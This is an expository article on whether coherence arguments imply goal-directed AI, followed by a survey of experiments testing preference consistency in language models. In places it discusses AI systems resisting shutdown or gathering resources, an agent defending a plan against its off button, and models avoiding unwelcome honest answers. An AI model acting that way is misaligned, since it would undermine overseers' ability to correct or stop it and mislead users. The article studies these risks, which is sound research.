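5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will pursue goals.

Here the test for dominance compares strategies in every respect the agent cares about, not just in every state. People who accept the conclusion often add that such systems would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

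### Yudkowsky's version

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to popularise the argument. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onions and the onions for mushrooms. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less.

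Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with.

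For choices under uncertainty, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets nothing if they lose a coin toss. If they win, a switch determines whether they get the sure $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to set it back.

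Yudkowsky describes the theorems behind such examples as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He doesn't present the examples themselves as proofs, and he names Wald's theorem as the real argument for expected utility. He also points out that the fruit example assumes Alice wants more of each fruit, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve.

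His prediction about AI is therefore approximate. According to *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote the pizza example, any incoherence that people can predict and that is large enough for them to care about will also harm the AI enough to be worth removing. The article makes an exception for incoherence that does the agent no harm. It also warns that a safe way of developing AI shouldn't depend on the AI becoming coherent.

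### Every policy maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals. Any policy perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever action the policy would take, given everything that has happened so far. The section on reward functions describes a similar case, in which an agent wants to do exactly what it does.

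Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit either of them, but neither seems to have a goal. Shah argues that the twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could have an excellent model of the world and never act on it.

The axioms rule out more behavior if the outcomes are snapshots of the world instead of whole histories, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would depend only on snapshots. The axioms also concern preferences at a single moment, while an observer sees a sequence of choices over time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has sided with Shah.

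If every policy maximises some utility function, the first premise never applies. For it to apply, we have to say what the agent's preferences are about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), using the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money and has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting just what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

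### Options that an agent doesn't rank

Thornley's main claim is that once we fix what the preferences are about, no theorem supports the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't mention dominated strategies. De Finetti's theorem is about sure losses, but restricts only beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominance, but it assumes that the agent can compare all outcomes, so it can't show that an agent must be able to.

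An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent such preferences, because it would have to give the album the same value as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

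The obvious way to exploit a gap takes two trades. Someone who has the egg and a dollar trades both for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but after both they have lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the person refuses the second trade and keeps the album, because they have already given up the egg with a dollar.

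This policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can look ahead. Suppose the policy rules out the egg alone, but the agent prefers the egg alone to the album. By transitivity, the album is also worse than the egg with a dollar. Everything the agent could get from the first swap would then be worse than what it had, so it wouldn't have made that swap.

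John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. This avoids the loss but can miss gains. An agent that has the egg would refuse to swap it for the album, even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes Thornley's policy as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it. It picks any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle with a strict step. GARP imposes the same condition on purchases.

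### Replies to Thornley

In a 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson argues that preferences should be complete. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on options it has already passed up. Thornley's policy violates this assumption. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is about what capable AI systems will do, and that a system has a good reason to remember past options if doing so protects it from losses.

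Yudkowsky objected in the comments that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. But an agent that lacks a preference doesn't have to accept every swap. He also compared agents with incomplete preferences to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. The comparison doesn't fit an agent that cares a great deal about most things and leaves only some pairs unranked.

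Agents with gaps could still turn down free money. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, so it may seem reasonable to take either. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should take the first box, because it offers the same chances of the egg or the album, plus a dollar either way.

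An agent that follows this advice still has incomplete preferences, but a set of utility functions can represent them. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness from a standard list of axioms for expected utility and gets a set of expected utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. In the example, some functions rank the egg higher and others the album, but they all rank the first box higher.

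Charlie Steiner raises the more serious objection that an agent following Thornley's policy will come to look as though its preferences are complete. After choosing the egg over the album, it can't accept a damaged version of the album, so it acts as if it preferred the egg to the damaged album. Each choice adds more such restrictions. Thornley agrees that enough varied choices would make the agent's preferences look complete, but says that this might take a very long time or never happen.

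Petersen limits how far this process can go. Suppose an agent can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but never eggs against albums. In decisions without chance events, it always remains free to choose either the best egg or the best album, even if new eggs or albums turn up unexpectedly. More generally, it remains free to choose at least one option from each group of comparable options.

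Wentworth objects that an agent that has settled on a plan acts as if its preferences were complete from then on. He is concerned with Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that don't resist shutdown, which relies on the agent having no preference between futures where someone presses the off button and futures where nobody does. If the agent starts by picking a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might defend that plan. Petersen replies that an agent offered the same options again could choose differently, and that the proposal has further requirements to prevent the agent from interfering with the button. The exchange doesn't settle whether these requirements are enough.

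Evidence about people suggests that incomplete preferences can be detected from behaviour. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows that data on many people's choices can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that all of them have complete preferences. The method needs a variable that affects the choices in a suitably limited way, and the paper applies it to voting in Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

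Thornley's proof also relies on the agent knowing which trades it will be offered. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C without knowing what comes next, a trader can charge it a penny to move to B and another to move to A. In the comments, Thornley says he has become less convinced that we can assume such foresight when predicting advanced AI, so there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences. He adds that a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales discusses considerations against this.

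### The pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. But she argues that what matters is which kinds of behaviour coherence makes more likely, and that this depends on what happens inside the agent.

In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one for $7 that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 but gets nothing that the $5 membership didn't offer. Some strange utility function fits these choices. But if the program actually works by weighing gym access against money, with different weights each time, it has a reason to change.

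Grace describes three ways this could happen. The agent could correct itself, its makers could correct it, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. She expects the corrected agent to want roughly what it wanted before. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

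She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence and change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to make this a priority, and the agent must respond by becoming more coherent rather than by deciding that the loss is acceptable.

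This pressure doesn't affect Shah's twitching robot if the robot has no preferences. It also gives an agent little reason to remove a preferential gap if Thornley's policy already prevents losses.

### When the losses are small

Real AI systems will at best nearly avoid waste, so the argument needs a weaker first premise, for instance that an agent far from every expected utility maximiser must suffer a large avoidable loss. Earlier sections proved versions of this for bets and decision rules, with a stability constant of 1, but those results assume that the bettor buys and sells at the same price, or that the payoffs are already numbers.

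Without such assumptions, the weaker premise fails too. An agent that would pay at most $1 for a bet that pays $100, and sell it for no less than $99, can avoid every sure loss, yet no single probability comes close to explaining both prices. One commenter on Thornley's post suggested that an agent with a gap is only "epsilon-different" from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley accepts that this may be true of an agent with one gap, but an agent can have any number of gaps.

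For an agent that does lose something, the strength of the pressure depends on how often the loss occurs and whether anyone exploits it. Suppose a red ball is worth 12 blue balls to Grace's agent, and sellers offer it red balls at random prices between 0 and 24 blue balls. If it mistakenly pays up to 15, it makes a bad purchase one time in eight and loses 1.5 on average each time, or about 0.19 per offer. If it pays up to 12.3, it makes a bad purchase one time in eighty and loses 0.15 on average each time, or about 0.002 per offer. As with the thermostat, making the error ten times smaller reduces the expected loss by a factor of a hundred.

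This changes if a hostile trader can exploit the agent's errors. Suppose the agent sometimes buys at 15 blue balls and sometimes sells at 9. A trader who knows when to approach it can gain 6 blue balls on each round trip. If the errors are ten times smaller, the trader's gain is only ten times smaller, at 0.6 balls. This fits a remark in *Agency and Coherence* that training puts less pressure on an AI system to become coherent than a world of scheming, coherent rivals would, although the pressure adds up with enough training.

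Small losses therefore don't remove the pressure Grace describes, but the pressure can end while some error remains. Over a thousand random offers, the smaller error makes the agent lose about two blue balls, which may be too few to make the error worth correcting. Over a million offers, the agent loses almost two thousand.

The errors that remain may still be large for others. For example, the firm that kept its old price after demand fell lost far less than its customers did. So an incoherence can be worth people's notice even when removing it isn't worth the AI's effort, which is a problem for the prediction in the Arbital article.

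### From near-coherence to goals

Even an almost perfectly coherent agent might do nothing but twitch. To rule this out, we need assumptions about what its utility function can depend on and how it behaves in different situations.

Suppose the twitching robot is in one of ten rooms and could go to any of the others, and its utility depends only on the room it ends up in. This rules out utility functions that reward twitching itself. But if we watch the robot in only one room, its behaviour is still optimal for a utility function that is highest in that room.

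We can test the robot by starting it in each room in turn. It never leaves the room it starts in, so it is exactly optimal only if all the rooms have equal utility. If we rule that out by giving the best room a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the robot loses 1 when it starts in the worst room. Outcomes, varied starting points and a fixed utility scale are together enough to show that the robot isn't nearly optimal in every test.

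Requiring a small average loss is not enough. If nine rooms are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0, the twitching robot loses only 0.1 on average, so it qualifies as an agent that mildly fails to avoid one room. A second robot heads for room 3 from every room except one, where it gets stuck. If only room 3 has any value, this robot also loses 0.1 on average, but it clearly has something like a goal.

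The difference appears when we compare each robot with one that picks a room at random. A random choice also averages 0.9 under the utility function that fits the twitching robot, but it averages 0.1 under the one that fits the second robot. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness uses a similar comparison with chance.

Assuming that goals are simple helps in a different way, by ruling out complicated utility functions that fit every test an observer has run but could imply almost anything about the next one. Shah thinks an AI with an explicit utility function would probably pursue goals, since the function would have to be fairly simple. But simplicity isn't enough without the restriction to outcomes, because "take the action that starts with A" is also simple.

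None of these assumptions follows from avoiding waste. Grace expects AI systems with preferences to start out caring about ordinary things like money, points and clicks, which would make the assumption about outcomes reasonable. Shah agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent robot just to twitch. Both are predictions about what people will build and how they will train it.

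## Tests of near-consistency in language models

The argument about avoiding waste predicts how AI systems will choose, and researchers can test parts of it on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Although nobody writes a utility function into these models, the more capable ones give answers that nearly fit a single ranking when researchers ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes. There is much less evidence that the models act to bring about the outcomes they rank highly.

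### A ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. For each pair of outcomes, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. Models answer partly at random, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

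They then fitted a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses the first outcome 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted left-out answers better for more capable models.

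Cycles also became rarer with capability. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%.

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The mean discrepancy was smaller in more capable models. A model might pass this test by doing arithmetic on the stated probabilities, so they also used events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners. On this second test, the correlation between capability and the discrepancy was −0.68.

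However, the theorems about approximate independence require a limit on the largest discrepancy, and the average can be small even when a few discrepancies are large. With 500 prizes, if no discrepancy exceeded 0.01, measured as a chance of the best prize, some expected utility function would be within about 0.09 of the model's valuation of every lottery.

The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This score counts an answer with only slightly lower utility as a complete failure, so it doesn't measure how far the other answers fell below the highest utility.

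### What a low cycle rate guarantees

If a model answers at random, a quarter of triples are cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three options form a cycle. A rate of 1% is far below that, but a model with a low rate can still have serious inconsistencies. Suppose a model's answers about 100 options match a perfect ranking, except that it prefers the worst option to the best. Each of the 98 options in between then forms a cycle with those two, so 98 of the 161,700 triples are cyclic, or 0.06%. If the model instead reverses two neighbouring options, there are no cycles, because its answers match a different ranking.

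To interpret a cycle rate, we need to know how many answers we would have to reverse to get a perfect ranking. The cycle rate gives a lower bound. With n options, each answer belongs to n − 2 triples, so if a share β of the answers contradict a ranking, the cycle rate is at most 3β. A cycle rate of 1% therefore means that at least 0.33% of the answers contradict any ranking we choose.

Conversely, Fox and Sudakov (2008) prove in *Unavoidable patterns* that if we must reverse at least εn² answers to get a ranking, the answers contain at least cε²n³ cycles, where c is a positive constant. They also show, with an explicit constant, that if there are t cycles, reversing at most 27√(nt) answers is enough to get a ranking.

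The proof picks an option that wins many comparisons and loses many, but belongs to few cycles. The options that beat it go into an upper group, and the options it beats go into a lower group. Whenever a lower option beats an upper one, the two form a cycle with the chosen option, so there are few such comparisons to reverse. The proof then splits each group in the same way.

For 500 outcomes, a cycle rate of 1% means about 207,000 cycles, so the theorem's bound on the number of answers that must be reversed to get a ranking, 27√(nt), is about 275,000. This is more than the total number of pairs, 124,750, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reversing at most half the answers is always enough to get a ranking, and the bound improves on this only when the cycle rate is below about 0.05%.

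Fox and Sudakov did not try to find the best constant, and a different argument reduces the 27 to 2. Rank the options by how many comparisons they win. For each answer that contradicts this ranking, count how many places apart the two options are, and let G be the total. Let eᵢ be the number of wins of the option in place i, minus the number it would have if there were no cycles. Then

G = t + ½(e₁² + … + eₙ²).

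The number of wins never falls as we go up the ranking, so the sum of squares is at most G, and therefore G is at most 2t. If b answers contradict the ranking, G is at least b²/(2n), because fewer than n pairs of options are one place apart, fewer than n are two places apart, and so on. Combining the two bounds gives b ≤ 2√(nt).

| Cycle rate among 500 outcomes | Answers to reverse, at most (factor 27) | Answers to reverse, at most (factor 2) |
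| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | no guarantee | 16% |
| 0.1% | no guarantee | 5% |
| 0.01% | 22% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 7% | 0.5% |

A cycle rate of 1% therefore guarantees that some ranking agrees with at least 84% of the answers, provided the sampled triples are typical.

That ranking might be very coarse. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, always prefers a higher tier to a lower one, and answers at random within a tier. About a fifth of its answers are then random, yet its cycle rate is only about 0.98%. If the five tiers each held many more outcomes, even the best ranking would disagree with nearly half of the random answers, or nearly 10% of all answers. So a bound that holds for every number of options could not be much lower than 10%, compared with the 16% in the table.

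A cycle rate of zero shows only that the answers follow some ranking, which may have nothing to do with values. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible donation recipients. As a control, they also asked for an alphabetical ranking, which the models produced almost perfectly.

### Budgets, tasks and diagnoses

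In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets instead of choosing between pairs. The budgets covered four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Afriat's efficiency index averaged more than 0.997 in every domain, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, and a simple fixed rule can get a perfect score.

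*Revealed Rationality* describes a 2025 study in which giving models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on investment portfolios. The models traded off risk against average return much as a textbook investor would, but they often gave different weights to two identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed.

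In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, choose between two tasks and then work on the one they chose. When the tasks were to answer Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend comes from models that tend to choose whichever option is in a particular position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was −0.43. With only 14 models, a rank correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. For a set of occupational tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the models, but then the trend could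 partly reflect better models being less affected by the order of the options, instead of having more consistent values.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs and preferences together. They asked models, including GPT-5, how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimises expected loss should diagnose the illness if its probability is above 50%, rule it out if below 12.5%, and otherwise defer. A model that reports a probability of 30% but diagnoses the illness has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for deferring.

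The researchers didn't know the models' costs, so they estimated the ones that best explained the decisions. Many of the models were fairly but not perfectly consistent with their estimated costs. But all the models struggled to describe those costs accurately, or to adopt different ones when prompted to.

### Wording and order

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that a model's apparent preferences can be a product of the test. They gave five models questions from international surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared versions of a cover letter written to reflect different cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on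 three of six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the option labels, and put long software logs before the questions. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

These results are compatible, because the correlation across very different outcomes can be high even when many close comparisons change. If the five-tier model ranked the outcomes within each tier in a new random order on a second test, the rank correlation between the two tests would still be about 0.96. The observed correlations are good evidence that models consistently prefer receiving $500,000 to an asteroid striking the Earth, but weaker evidence about how they compare similar outcomes.

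The order of the options also matters. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, for example, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as option A. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing A as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. In support of this, they found that averaging over both orders, which treats such pairs as ties, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting left-out answers.

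But the model might instead have a preferential gap, and the three amounts in the example are too far apart to tell. If it kept choosing A in both orders at $3,100, that would suggest it has a gap or ignores small differences.

### Forced choices

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries using two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

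So this ranking appeared only when the model had to choose. That doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since an indifferent model would have no reason to keep favouring the same countries. The model may also have learned to say that all lives are equally valuable, however it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if asked outright. A slight preference that only breaks ties would explain both results, but calling it a willingness to sacrifice ten lives for one would be misleading.

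In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where these values conflict. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the direct comparisons.

Leaving out these neutral answers made the remaining ones better at predicting forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that some of the models' stated preferences are real, but that forced questions also produce many arbitrary answers. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, which made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

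"Equal preference" and "depends" may also mean different things. A model that answers "depends" might have a complete ranking of fully described situations but be given a question that leaves out relevant details, or it might have no ranking even with all the details. Neither a forced choice nor a single neutral option can distinguish these cases.

### From rankings to actions

In all these tests, a model chooses between options it is given. Pursuing a goal also involves working to bring about an outcome. Researchers have looked for signs of this in several experiments, with mixed results.

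Slama and colleagues found that the five models' rankings of donation recipients strongly predicted their advice on where to donate, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 for pairwise advice. The models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about recipients they ranked low. They did both without being told to act on their preferences. But advising someone to donate to A over B is very close to saying you prefer A, so the advice is a fairly weak test.

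The researchers also told the models that correct answers on a reading test would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. On tasks that required several steps and tools, the researchers found no effect in any model.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) ran a more direct test. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write an essay, a translation or some other text for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. A panel of other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

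| Comparison | How often the first text won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instructions to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges could tell the difference. Most of the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different groups, so perhaps the models had reason to do their best for both. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that promising a high-ranked outcome did not produce better texts than promising nothing.

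The result for harmful outcomes shows that a stated consequence can affect a model's work. But this result may not reflect the model's own ranking of outcomes, because the researchers chose ones that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a simple game in which they could score 1, 2 or 3 points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or tighter human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five showed a coherent trade-off between points and the consequence, and 26 showed none. But a model that always takes the 3 points is perfectly consistent, and the prompt included an instruction to maximise points. The lack of a trade-off is therefore evidence that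 the consequence didn't outweigh the points in the model's choices, not that those choices were incoherent.

Preferences fitted to simple questions can also fail to predict choices in games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predicted and actual choices in the final round of each game, where a model has no later moves to plan for. The two differed, most consistently in how much money the models ended up with.

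Wang and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that preferences affect what models do, at least when they can choose their work. For example, the models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one.

None of these experiments tests whether a model would seek out a highly ranked outcome that its instructions don't mention, or find another route if someone blocked the obvious one. Testing this would require varying the obstacles and starting points and comparing the results with chance, as with the twitching robot.

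Some evidence suggests that the rankings reflect something inside the models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a pattern of internal activity in two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. The pattern still predicts their choices when a prompt changes their preferences, for instance by giving them a different persona. But a model's preferences can differ radically between personas, so a ranking measured under one prompt may not hold under another.
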